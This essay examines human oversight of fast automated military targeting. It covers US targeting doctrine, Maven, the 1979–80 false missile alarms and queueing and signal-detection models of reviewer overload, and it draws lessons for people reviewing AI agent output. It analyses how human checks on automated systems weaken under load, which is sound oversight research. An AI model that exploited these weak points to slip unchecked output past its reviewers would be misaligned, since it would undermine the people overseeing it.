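# Human Oversight of Fast Automated Targeting: The Record from 1967 to 2026 and Its Lessons for AI Agents

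## How a detection becomes a decision to strike

Human oversight of automated targeting means that people check what sensors and computers propose before anyone fires a weapon. Armed forces have worked this way since the 1960s. Proposals now come faster because there are more sensors and software does much of the first sorting, but people still need time to look, compare and ask questions. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to secure control over decisions made with artificial intelligence.

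Much of the public argument is about who makes the final decision. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain (military slang for the steps from finding a target to striking it) from AI that controls it. That distinction matters, but even when AI only supports the kill chain, a commander may have neither the time nor the sources to check whether its proposal is correct. Whether the commander's approval is a real check depends mostly on the earlier steps.

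Those steps make up the sensor-to-decision chain, which runs from a sensor reading through a decision to act to an assessment of the result. A candidate is anything the automated part of the chain puts forward for a person to accept or reject. In war, a candidate may be a possible target or an alarm. Companies now also run AI agent pipelines, in which AI models carry out tasks in many steps and people approve, review or sample the results. In these pipelines, a candidate may be a code change or a bug report.

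### One truck, step by step

The United States has published its targeting procedure in unusual detail. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American doctrine for joint targeting, sets out six steps for handling a target that turns up during operations: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 but did not publish it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that in the new edition AI could start some steps under human supervision, whereas the earlier procedure had a human operator start each action.

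A drone filming a road at the edge of a town might show a stationary flatbed truck with a long tube under a tarpaulin. The truck could be a rocket launcher or a rig for drilling wells.

Detection begins when software marks an object in a sensor image as worth attention. In Maven Smart System, the American military's main AI targeting software, computer-vision models draw a yellow box around the object, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. A truck marked this way becomes a candidate target. The person at the screen has to check that the box contains a vehicle and not a shed, and can do so quickly because the picture contains everything needed.

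Identification is harder. Software can compare the outline with labelled images and propose the label "launcher", but the reviewer should ask whether the visible features could distinguish a launcher from a drilling rig. To answer that, the reviewer needs reference data, the stored records against which people check candidates. Here, these are pictures of known launchers, lists of enemy equipment and reports on which units operate nearby. A second camera looking at the same tarpaulin adds little, but an intercepted radio message from a launcher crew would add a lot because it would provide independent confirmation, meaning evidence that does not share the camera's error.

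The next step is to locate the truck. Software can turn the drone's position and camera angle into coordinates, and an analyst compares them with measured imagery to make sure they fall on the truck and not on the house behind it. If the truck drives off, sensors have to follow it. If they lose it, the next flatbed on that road may be a different one, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect the fix step, and possibly the find step, to start again.

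Vetting checks whether the information behind the candidate is correct. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), intelligence agencies examine nine elements of a target file, including its location, function, description and sourcing. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency each cast one of four votes: concur, concur with comments, nonconcur or abstain. An agency with no expertise or intelligence on the candidate is supposed to abstain, so a file can pass without every agency having checked it. Software can gather old sightings, flag contradictions and catch a mistyped coordinate, but reading an out-of-date record faster does not update it. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, therefore seems too hopeful when he sees the potential to eliminate human-introduced error from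 vetting in the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed*.

Validation checks whether acting on a correct candidate is lawful, permitted and useful. Operations staff and a legal adviser check the truck against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that limit when troops may use force. They also consult the no-strike list of places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces may not attack. A computer can match coordinates against that list instantly, but it will find only the places that somebody has entered.

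Because the Pentagon stores its target lists and no-strike lists in the same database, one outdated entry can make both wrong. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) required commands to keep their no-strike lists in the Modernized Integrated Database, and the 2016 standards put the target lists there too. If a barracks became a school and nobody updated the entry, the building could be on the target list and missing from the no-strike list, and comparing the two would not reveal the error.

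Next, analysts estimate civilian harm. They check what lies inside the area a given weapon would affect and, at the most detailed of five levels, use population-density tables to estimate casualties. Software does this arithmetic well, but people have to judge whether the tables fit the street that day, when there may be a market on it. In the 2015 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the method's first question to make clear that identifying the target is not primarily this analyst's job. The analyst therefore starts with a truck already identified as a launcher. If it is actually a drilling rig, its crew are civilians, and an estimate that counts only bystanders wrongly leaves them out.

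A commander decides at the approval step whether to strike. Software can rank the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The commander should check that the earlier steps took place and that nothing has changed since, but usually does so from a summary rather than the video. The Joint Chiefs of Staff forbid basing the decision on a casualty number alone, and they refer strikes whose expected harm exceeds a set level to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

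During the attack, the crew keep checking that the object in the sight is still the same truck and that nobody has walked up to it. The last step is damage assessment, the judgement of what the weapon hit and with what effect. A computer can compare images from before and after the strike, but a burnt-out truck shows only that the weapon hit it. Unless someone checks whether the truck was carrying rockets under its tarpaulin, a strike on a wrongly identified truck will be recorded as a success.

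### Where vetting and validation come apart

Suppose the truck really is a launcher, and it belongs to a militia that signed a ceasefire the week before. The target passes vetting because the agencies confirm every detail, but it fails validation because the rules of engagement no longer permit an attack on that militia.

Now suppose the truck is a drilling rig, but the file describes it as a launcher. The target passes validation because the commander wants launchers destroyed, the law permits it, and the road is far from anything on the no-strike list. Only vetting could have stopped this strike. A more careful lawyer would not have helped, because the lawyer reviews the description and never sees the truck. The legal article *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* (international humanitarian law) notes more generally that commanders and lawyers rely heavily on intelligence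 assessments when they judge whether an attack is lawful, and that weak intelligence can lead them to wrong conclusions.

The term "validation" can be confusing. CSIS uses it for human confirmation of the labels that AI puts on objects. In the military's own terms, that check is part of identification and vetting, and validation is a separate step that includes deciding whether an attack would be lawful.

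The Pentagon's own documents differ on how much vetting is enough. In the 2016 standards, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the importance of vetting "cannot be overstated" and advised commanders against skipping it. In the doctrine two years later, they called vetting "optional" and reserved it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use. They argued that vetting every target would strain the agencies and draw attention away from the risky cases. That is a fair argument when reviewers are scarce, but it assumes that somebody can tell which targets are risky before the check that would reveal it. Even a vote against a target does not bind the commander.

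### Targets planned for months and targets that appear

The truck is a fleeting target because nobody knew of it that morning and it may be gone in an hour. The doctrine calls work on such targets dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting deals with planned targets, such as a command bunker, which can sit in a file for months before a war begins. In a middle case, staff prepare an attack on something they expect to find but don't know when it will appear.

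The routine for a planned target is slow. The 2016 standards give the agencies ten working days to answer a vetting request and suggest about 20 candidates per session. An expedited request gets an answer within 48 hours, but the command has to justify the urgency. Even 48 hours is too slow for a fleeting target like the truck. For these targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour but accept less detail before the attack. An aircraft that carries both the camera and the weapon can take a target through every step from detection to attack, with a much shorter approval process.

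Planned targets have a different problem, which is that the intelligence behind them can go out of date. Before an attack, staff are supposed to confirm the earlier decisions. Each command also limits how old the supporting intelligence may be, and a target whose intelligence is older than that should come off the list until the agencies have vetted it again. Within the limit, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want a new vetting only if someone has observed a significant change in how the site is used, so the rule works only if someone is watching the site.

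A strike rate is a poor guide to how long each target was checked. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attacks on Iran in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That averages one every 86 seconds, but the time spent checking each target could have been very different, because many teams work in parallel and analysts may have prepared much of the list long before. If they did, it is possible that no one had looked at a given building recently. Judging how well the targets were checked would require the share that were planned in advance, the date someone last looked at each, the number of reviewers and the number of candidates they rejected.

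### Words for error and speed

A false alarm is a wrong candidate that the system puts forward, such as the drilling rig labelled as a launcher. A "miss" can mean either that the system failed to put forward a real launcher or that a reviewer failed to catch a wrong candidate.

The base rate is the share of real cases among everything the system examines. On a road where nearly every flatbed carries pipes or timber, the base rate of launchers is very low.

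Throughput is the number of candidates that pass through the chain in a given time, whether the decisions about them are good or bad. Tempo pressure is a demand to decide by a deadline, or at a rate, that the reviewer does not set. Either can be high while the other is low. An office with enough staff can handle thousands of files a week without tempo pressure, while a single officer with one radar contact and three minutes to decide is under a great deal of it.

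Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, or to overlook what the machine does not flag. A reviewer who studies every yellow box carefully but never looks at the rest of the picture shows the second form.

### The cases and the evidence for them

Much of the public record on human checking comes from six episodes.

- Missile warning, 1979 and 1980: American warning systems showed Soviet missile attacks that were not happening. Government auditors and Congress investigated.
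- Aegis, 1988: the crew of a US Navy cruiser with this air-defence system shot down an Iranian airliner. Navy investigators could compare the crew's memories with data that the ship had recorded.
- Patriot, 2003: American air-defence batteries shot down allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. British and American official inquiries followed.
- Project Maven, from 2017: this Pentagon programme brought AI first to drone video and later to targeting as a whole. Programme and exercise figures make up most of the evidence.
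- Gaza, from 2021: the Israeli military used software that proposes buildings and people as targets. What outsiders know comes largely from unnamed officers, leaked documents and the military's replies.
- Iran, 2026: American forces used Maven in a large air campaign, in which a strike hit a school in the town of Minab. There are official strike counts, a sworn declaration by a Pentagon official, testimony to Congress, inquiries into the school strike and outside legal analyses such as Orenstein's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026).

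Each kind of evidence has limits. Officials choose which figures to release, and they tend to count strikes rather than the proposed targets that reviewers rejected. A witness knows one unit for a few months and may have reasons to blame or excuse it. Investigators usually arrive after a disaster or a near-disaster, so they learn a great deal about one failed check but little about how often the same check worked. Experimenters can change the speed while holding everything else constant, which nobody can do in a war, but their volunteers judge invented targets with no lives at stake.

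## What theory predicts when candidates arrive faster than people can check them

Queueing theory, search theory, signal detection theory and research on automation in organisations all make predictions about how speed affects checking, but each leaves out things that matter in war. Most of the numbers below are invented. They illustrate how strongly one quantity depends on another and don't measure how well any real targeting office performs.

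### Waiting in line

If a reviewer can check ten candidates an hour on average and five arrive each hour, the average time from a candidate's arrival to the end of its check is 12 minutes. With nine arrivals an hour, the average is one hour. With 9.9, it is ten hours, so a 10% rise in arrivals makes the average time ten times as long. In this simplest kind of queue, the average time is 1/(m − a) hours, where m is the number of candidates the reviewer can check in an hour and a is the number that arrive.

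This happens because candidates arrive irregularly. If none come for twenty minutes, the reviewer cannot save that time for later, when four come at once. A busier reviewer has fewer gaps in which to catch up, and at ten arrivals an hour the line grows without limit. A team that shares one line copes better than a single reviewer, but its delays also rise sharply as arrivals approach the most it can handle.

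Delay also depends on how much the checks vary in length. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, modelled a team that checks AI drafts and later repairs the errors it overlooked. In their example, a task takes an average of one hour of human time by hand and 0.85 hours with AI, but a few of the AI tasks come back for long repairs. When one task arrives every two hours, the average wait in their model is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI, even though AI reduces the total work. AI shortens the wait only above about 0.76 tasks an hour, when a team working by hand is getting close to its limit. In a targeting office, the long repair might mean calling two other agencies about a doubtful truck while every other file waits.

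The simple formula also assumes that candidates remain available until someone checks them, but a truck may drive off within the hour when the wait is ten hours. Once there is a deadline, reviewers can shorten their checks, drop candidates or approve them unchecked. Queueing theory does not predict which they will do. Dropping candidates lets some real launchers escape, while approving them unchecked endangers anyone near a wrongly identified truck. An office's default action when time runs out on a file therefore matters a great deal.

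Another option is to slow the arrival of candidates. For companies that run AI agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum load per reviewer. Above that load, the company would have to add delay, pause low-priority agents or find more reviewers. A military command could do the same with planned targets, but a crew watching incoming missiles has no way to slow their arrival.

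Shorter checks can also be a reasonable response to a long line, even without laziness or automation bias. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at each draft, judges the risk of an error and checks the draft only if the risk is above a threshold. Every minute of checking delays everything behind it, so the best threshold rises as the line grows. In one example, risky drafts become more common, the line lengthens, and the best threshold rises from about 11% to about 33%. The reviewer then passes a draft with a 30% chance of error without checking it. The threshold is lower when an overlooked error does more harm, so a commander who gives enough weight to avoiding wrongful strikes would accept long delays instead. The model takes that weight as given.

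Hiring more reviewers delays overload but may not prevent it if the number of items keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) starts from the condition that the number of items times the review time per item must not exceed the reviewers' total time. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time that remains. Naito limits the argument to fields such as patent examination, where outsiders can submit as much as they like. A targeting office is different because its own commanders decide how many planned targets they want, so an overload of planned targets is largely their choice.

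### Less time for each check

A queue model that assumes every check works equally well leaves out what reviewers overlook when they are rushed. For example, twenty reviewers who each work ten hours a day have a total of 12,000 minutes. That allows 150 minutes per candidate if 80 arrive in a day, but 12 minutes if 1,000 arrive.

We assume that 10% of candidates are wrong, and that a reviewer who spends t minutes on a wrong candidate has a 1 − exp(−t/30) chance of catching the error. This means that a reviewer who hasn't yet found the error has the same chance of finding it in the next minute, however long they have already looked, and would need 30 minutes on average. With 150 minutes per candidate, reviewers miss 0.7% of errors, so eight wrong candidates a day result in about 0.05 wrong approvals a day, or one every 19 days. With 12 minutes per candidate, they miss 67% of errors, so 100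 wrong candidates a day result in about 67 wrong approvals a day. Wrong approvals therefore increase more than 1,200-fold when the number of candidates increases 12.5-fold.

A better machine could bring wrong approvals back to 0.05 a day at the higher flow, but only if the share of wrong candidates fell from 10% to about 0.008%, or one in 12,000. Confirming that a machine was that accurate would be hard. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a standard statistical rule: to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below some limit, people have to check a number of cases equal to about three divided by that limit and find no errors. Here that means checking roughly 37,000 candidates without finding an error, which would take more than fifteen months at 80 a day.

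Another possibility is to give reviewers better tools, which would have to cut the average time to find an error from 30 minutes to about 1.6 minutes.

The curve in this example is an assumption. Lijo traces it to Bernard Koopman's search theory of 1946, which describes someone who looks steadily for a hidden object without knowing where it is. Reviewers of target files may instead find the obvious errors early and then make slow progress. For that case, Lijo uses a curve that becomes 1 − exp(−√(t/30)) with the numbers here. Some errors may also be impossible to find from the desk, for instance because the facility database is out of date. Bartolucci and Vivo's model allows for such errors, and the last row below shows the result if they make up a fifth of the total.

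| How reviewers find errors | Wrong approvals a day, 80 candidates | Wrong approvals a day, 1,000 candidates | Machine error share needed to keep the first figure at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady search | 0.05 | 67 | 0.008% |
| Quick at first, then slow | 0.9 | 53 | 0.16% |
| Steady search, but a fifth of errors cannot be found | 1.6 | 74 | 0.22% |

The choice of curve greatly changes the figures for the slow office. It matters much less for the fast office, where reviewers have only 12 minutes per file and miss more than half of the errors on all three curves. Wrong approvals rise much faster than the flow of files in every row, but whether they rise more than a thousandfold depends on the curve.

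Some evidence from real work points the same way. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid.

The example understates how much automation could help, because it gives every candidate the same review time. Suppose software could sort the 1,000 candidates so that all 100 wrong ones were among 200 marked as risky. Reviewers who checked only those 200 would have an hour for each, and wrong approvals would fall from 67 a day to about 14. If ten of the wrong candidates were among the 800 that nobody checked, there would still be only about 22 wrong approvals a day. But as with optional vetting, somebody has to know which candidates are risky before anyone has checked them.

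The example also keeps checking time fixed as the machine improves. In Lijo's model, reviewers choose the checking time that minimises the total time lost, counting both their own minutes and the trouble from errors they miss. In Lijo's illustration, an error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 minutes to repair, and it causes 600 minutes of trouble if nobody finds it. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. The best checking time is about 12 minutes if the machine errs 10% of the time, and less than a minute if it errs 1% of the time. In both cases, reviewers miss errors in about 0.85% of all drafts, because they use the whole improvement to save time. If the office then takes on more work, the number of missed errors rises even though the machine is ten times as accurate.

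Trusting the machine too much is worse. A reviewer who believes that a machine with a 10% error rate errs only 1% of the time saves about 12 minutes per draft but lets through ten times as many errors. Lijo finds a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft once the time later lost to those errors is counted. An office that measures only how fast its reviewers work would record this as a gain. Lijo measures the harm from errors in minutes, though, and it is not obvious how to do that when a drilling crew is wrongly killed.

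### Rare targets and moving thresholds

The 10% error share was also an assumption, and whether it is realistic depends on how rare real targets are. Let b be the base rate. Let h be the hit rate, meaning the share of real cases that the system flags, and let f be the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless cases that it flags. Among everything the system examines, the real cases it flags make up b × h and the harmless cases it flags make up (1 − b) × f. The share of flagged cases that are real is therefore

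b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f).

Suppose software examines 100,000 vehicles, of which one in a thousand is a launcher. If it flags 90% of launchers and 1% of other vehicles, it will flag 90 launchers and 999 other vehicles, so only about 8% of the candidates will be launchers. Flagging every launcher would raise that share to 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

On a road where one vehicle in fifty is a launcher, about 65% of the same software's candidates will be real. An accuracy figure from one place is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in another place with a different base rate. Commanders who get more sensors will probably cover the most promising roads first, in which case a smaller share of the candidates from each added road will be real.

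Computer security has long had this problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small network with a million log records and two break-ins a day. With 100 false alarms a day, at most 2% of alarms are real, even if the system detects every break-in. Axelsson thought the security officer would soon learn to ignore all alarms, including the real ones. This is a plausible guess about people, but it does not follow from the arithmetic.

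Signal detection theory models how a reviewer judges a flagged case. Some drilling rigs look very much like launchers, so scoring each truck by how much it looks like a launcher gives two overlapping bell curves, one for rigs and one for launchers. Sensitivity is the distance between the curves, which measures how well the reviewer can tell the two groups apart. The threshold is the score above which the reviewer approves. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Reducing both requires more sensitivity, which in practice means a longer look or another source.

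The best threshold depends on the base rate and on what each mistake costs. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, set out the calculation, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. If correct decisions cost nothing, the rule that follows is to approve when the evidence favours "launcher" over "rig" by more than

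(share of wrong candidates / share of real ones) × (cost of a wrongful strike / cost of letting a launcher go).

If 10% of candidates are wrong and a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a missed launcher, the reviewer should approve only when the evidence favours "launcher" by a factor of at least about 1.1. If the launcher is about to fire on the reviewer's own base, making the two mistakes equally bad, the factor drops to one ninth, and the reviewer should approve even if the picture is eight times as likely to come from a rig as from a launcher. Time pressure can therefore lower the threshold by making a missed launcher worse, even when the evidence about the truck stays the same.

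Time pressure can also reduce sensitivity, because a short look gives the reviewer less evidence. The table compares a long look, where the bell curves are two standard deviations apart, to a short look, where they are half a standard deviation apart. The reviewer uses the best threshold in each case.

| | A wrongful strike costs ten times as much as a missed launcher | Both mistakes cost the same |
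|---|---|---|
| Long look | Approves 15% of wrong candidates and rejects 17% of real ones | Approves 54% of wrong candidates and rejects 2% of real ones |
| Short look | Approves 32% of wrong candidates and rejects 48% of real ones | Approves practically everything |

The bottom right corner is the case to worry about, because the check has no effect even though the reviewer is doing as well as anyone could with so little evidence. More time or independent confirmation would help, but telling the reviewer to be more careful would not.

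A wrong belief about the base rate does similar damage. A reviewer who learned the work where 90% of candidates were real may move to a province where 8% are, and the screen may look the same in both places. If false alarms and misses are equally harmful, the reviewer should now accept "launcher" only when the evidence favours it by a factor of about 11. That is about a hundred times the factor of one ninth that was enough before.

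Real reviewers do not calculate any of this, and Lynn and colleagues note that people in experiments do not easily adjust their thresholds to the stated penalties for errors. The theory therefore predicts the direction in which a sensible reviewer would shift the threshold, but experiments are needed to measure how time pressure and rare errors affect people.

### What organisations do with the time they save

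So far we have taken the rate at which candidates arrive as given. In a real organisation, someone sets that rate, knowing how fast the reviewers have become.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied factories and cockpits where computers had taken over the routine work. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) pointed out that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people an arbitrary collection of other tasks, including watching the computer. Even a motivated person can keep watching for only about half an hour when little happens on the screen. People also lose the skills they would need to take over. An analyst who has spent two years confirming yellow boxes may no longer be good at finding a launcher in a raw image, a skill needed to notice that a box is wrong.

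Bainbridge also saw a problem that better training cannot solve. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. A person therefore cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge argued that if someone has to check the details, the computer must work by methods, and at a rate, that the person can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. This requirement conflicts with the usual reason for automating targeting, which is speed.

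Other research examines how managers respond to efficiency. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, formulated the law of stretched systems: "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity". When a new technology makes work easier, organisations use the gain to do more work and do it faster. Woods credited the idea to earlier researchers, including Larry Hirschhorn. Hollnagel (2018) also attributes the law to Hirschhorn, but words it more broadly to cover improvements made for any reason. *Going Solid* (2005) applies the law to hospitals, which routinely work at the limit of their capacity.

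Woods's main illustration comes from a study of the 1991 Gulf War by Anthony Cordesman and Abraham Wagner, though Woods replaced the military terms in the quotation with general ones. Cordesman and Wagner found that much of the new equipment was supposed to reduce fatigue and simplify operators' tasks, but that leaders used nearly every such advance to ask for more work, done faster and in more complex ways.

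This law is rather loose. Woods based it on observations of many workplaces, and it doesn't specify how much of a gain managers will use to raise output or when they will hold back. Almost any busy office can therefore be made to fit it afterwards. It is better to treat it as a prediction, which can turn out false in a particular case, about what commanders will do with spare capacity.

The opposite prediction, which has considerable merit, is that automation removes clerical work and leaves people more time for judgement. Suppose reviewers spend 90 of the 150 minutes per candidate fetching old images, copying coordinates and filling in forms, leaving only 60 to look for errors. On the steady-search curve, the office then makes about one wrong approval a day. Software that cuts the clerical work to 10 minutes leaves 140 for judgement, and wrong approvals fall to about one every two weeks,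 without reviewers working harder or commanders giving up targets.

Some of the evidence that Bainbridge reviewed supports this view. In a cockpit simulator, pilots did better with an autopilot when they had a lot to do, but worse with one when the task was simple. In another study, pilots dealing with an aircraft emergency planned more when an autopilot was flying, presumably because it freed them to think. Queueing theory also supports the view. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a team that receives 1.1 tasks an hour and works by hand falls steadily further behind, but it can keep up if it sends more than about 61% of the tasks through AI. This works only if checking and repairing the AI's work takes less human time than doing the task by hand. In Lijo's model, tools that make errors easier to find reduce both the errors that get through and the total cost, whereas greater accuracy alone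 mostly saves time.

Both sides can accept all of this, because they disagree about the flow of candidates. If the command keeps to 80 candidates, the new software makes checking much better. If it raises the flow to 171 with the same software, reviewers have the same 60 minutes for judgement as they had before the software, and wrong approvals rise from one a day to a little over two. At 1,000, reviewers have 2 minutes left for judgement and wrongly approve about 94 candidates a day.

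Researchers could test which prediction is right for a given office by measuring the minutes of judgement per candidate, separately from the clerical minutes, before and after the software arrived. Those minutes should rise and stay up if automation frees people to think. Under the law of stretched systems, they may rise at first but should fall back as commanders ask for more targets or move reviewers to other work. Measuring only the total time per candidate is not enough, because it can fall while the time for judgement rises. If the office in the example went from 80 candidates a day to 100, the total would drop from 150 minutes to 120, but the part left for judgement would rise from 60 to 110. Staffing figures, such as those published for Project Maven, are not enough on their own either, because a smaller team may be doing less clerical work or less checking.

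One would also need to know whether the checking still works, because a falling rejection rate might mean either that the machine has improved or that reviewers have stopped looking carefully. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests mixing known bad cases into the candidates awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch as many of these as before while rejecting fewer ordinary candidates, the machine has probably improved. If they catch fewer, the office has gained speed by weakening its checks.

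## Official investigations: missile warning and air defence

On 9 November 1979, the American officers who watched for a Soviet nuclear attack were tested by accident when a simulated attack from a computer test appeared on their live screens. It showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines.

The missile-warning officers had minutes to work out that no missiles were coming, and they did. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes also had minutes, but shot down an airliner. In 2003, the crew of a Patriot air-defence battery in Iraq had about one minute and shot down an allied aircraft. Official investigators examined all three episodes in enough detail to compare what the operators could check.

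### False attacks on the screen

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, assessed the warning data. Satellites detected the heat of burning rocket motors, and radars tracked the missiles. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine would take less.

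Some of the data went straight from the sensors to four command posts: those of NORAD and the Strategic Air Command (which ran the nuclear bombers), one in the Pentagon and a reserve post in Maryland. NORAD's computers also analysed the data and sent the results to the other three posts. An officer at Strategic Air Command could therefore compare the data from the sensors with the results from NORAD's computers.

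When the data were doubtful, the posts held a conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers compared what they saw. A threat assessment conference brought in senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started some protective measures. A missile attack conference would have included the President, but nobody had ever called one. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the conferences held over 18 months in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, their report to the Armed Services Committee.

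| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conferences on routine events | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences dealt with things such as natural heat sources that resemble a rocket motor. The officers held about seven missile display conferences a day in total. A possible threat came up about every four days, and they held a threat assessment conference about every four and a half months.

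The GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. The senators' figure of four is probably right, because a White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), places the response below the level of a threat assessment conference.

Real objects caused two of the four. In March 1980, Soviet submarines fired four missiles in a training exercise. The possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). William Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser.

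The other real object was a piece of a rocket falling out of orbit on 3 October 1979. One of three West Coast radars reported "with high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described listening to the call at four in the morning and wondering how to use the four or five minutes that remained. The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense, but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom could have put the President on the line at once, but the President would have had more authority and only the same uncertain data.

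The false attack of 9 November was much larger. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told Carter in a memorandum that officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds (passed on in Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). The satellites and radars were working normally and showed none of the missiles on NORAD's display. The officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes. By then, some protective measures had started. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the President's airborne command post took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

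Brown's account may be too favourable. In another summary of the same alarm, the National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". If so, NORAD was slower to recognise the error than Brown told the President, and it mattered even more that the other posts had their own data from the sensors.

Nobody fully explained how the simulation reached the live system. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

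### A chip that wrote twos

The alarms of June 1980 had a different cause, a faulty chip in the equipment that assembled NORAD's messages to the other posts. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent these posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began to replace some zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, and NORAD had no screen that showed what it was sending.

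At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The officers called NORAD, which saw nothing. In less than two minutes, they sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. They took this precaution even when they knew the data were doubtful.

Brown described what happened next to Carter in the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Six minutes after the first false number, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and shortly afterwards it showed 220 that had supposedly already landed. The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference and then a threat assessment conference. The alert took 32 minutes to resolve.

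NORAD installed a software change meant to catch any further false warnings, then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the displays showed false missiles again despite the change, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays, and Strategic Air Command ended its alert after 17 minutes.

Duty officers' doubts may not have reached everyone quickly. The National Security Archive quotes Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, retelling a story from Brzezinski. During one of these alarms, Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the President when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. The story is second-hand, but if it is accurate, the President's adviser took the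 attack seriously for several minutes.

### Why the officers caught the errors

Hart and Goldwater found that on 3 June all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers.

The first reason is the clearest example of independent confirmation in the public record. The faulty equipment generated the false missiles after NORAD's computers had analysed the data, and the direct feeds bypassed that equipment. The sensor indications appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so officers didn't have to look elsewhere to compare them. Brown said this made them suspect a false alarm from the beginning.

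Some invented numbers illustrate how much independence matters. Suppose each of two warning channels falsely shows an attack during one minute in 100,000, or about five minutes a year. If the channels fail independently, both will show a false attack during one minute in ten billion, or about one minute in 19,000 years. If a tenth of each channel's false minutes come from a shared fault, that rises to about one minute every two years. A second screen therefore adds little protection if it depends on the same computer as the first.

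The independence in 1980 was incomplete. The radars that watched for land-based missiles reported only to NORAD. When false data from those radars reached Strategic Air Command, its officers could not look at the radar feed themselves and had to rely on the satellites and a telephone call to NORAD.

The officers also had a procedure for uncertain warnings. They could treat a warning as unresolved, call a conference and ask NORAD's commander for a judgement before anyone had to choose between war and peace. The immediate step was to start the bombers' engines, which protected the aircraft and was easy to reverse. Sending them to attack would have required many more decisions by senior leaders. But on 3 June the threat assessment conference itself set off preparations at Pacific Command, whose airborne command post took off after NORAD had already confirmed that nothing was coming. The Pentagon's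 duty officer had called the conference partly to make sure everyone knew that there was no threat.

The small number of serious alarms also helped. A possible threat arose about once every four days, so several command posts could give each one their full attention. The same officers could not have held a conference on each one if there had been a thousand a day.

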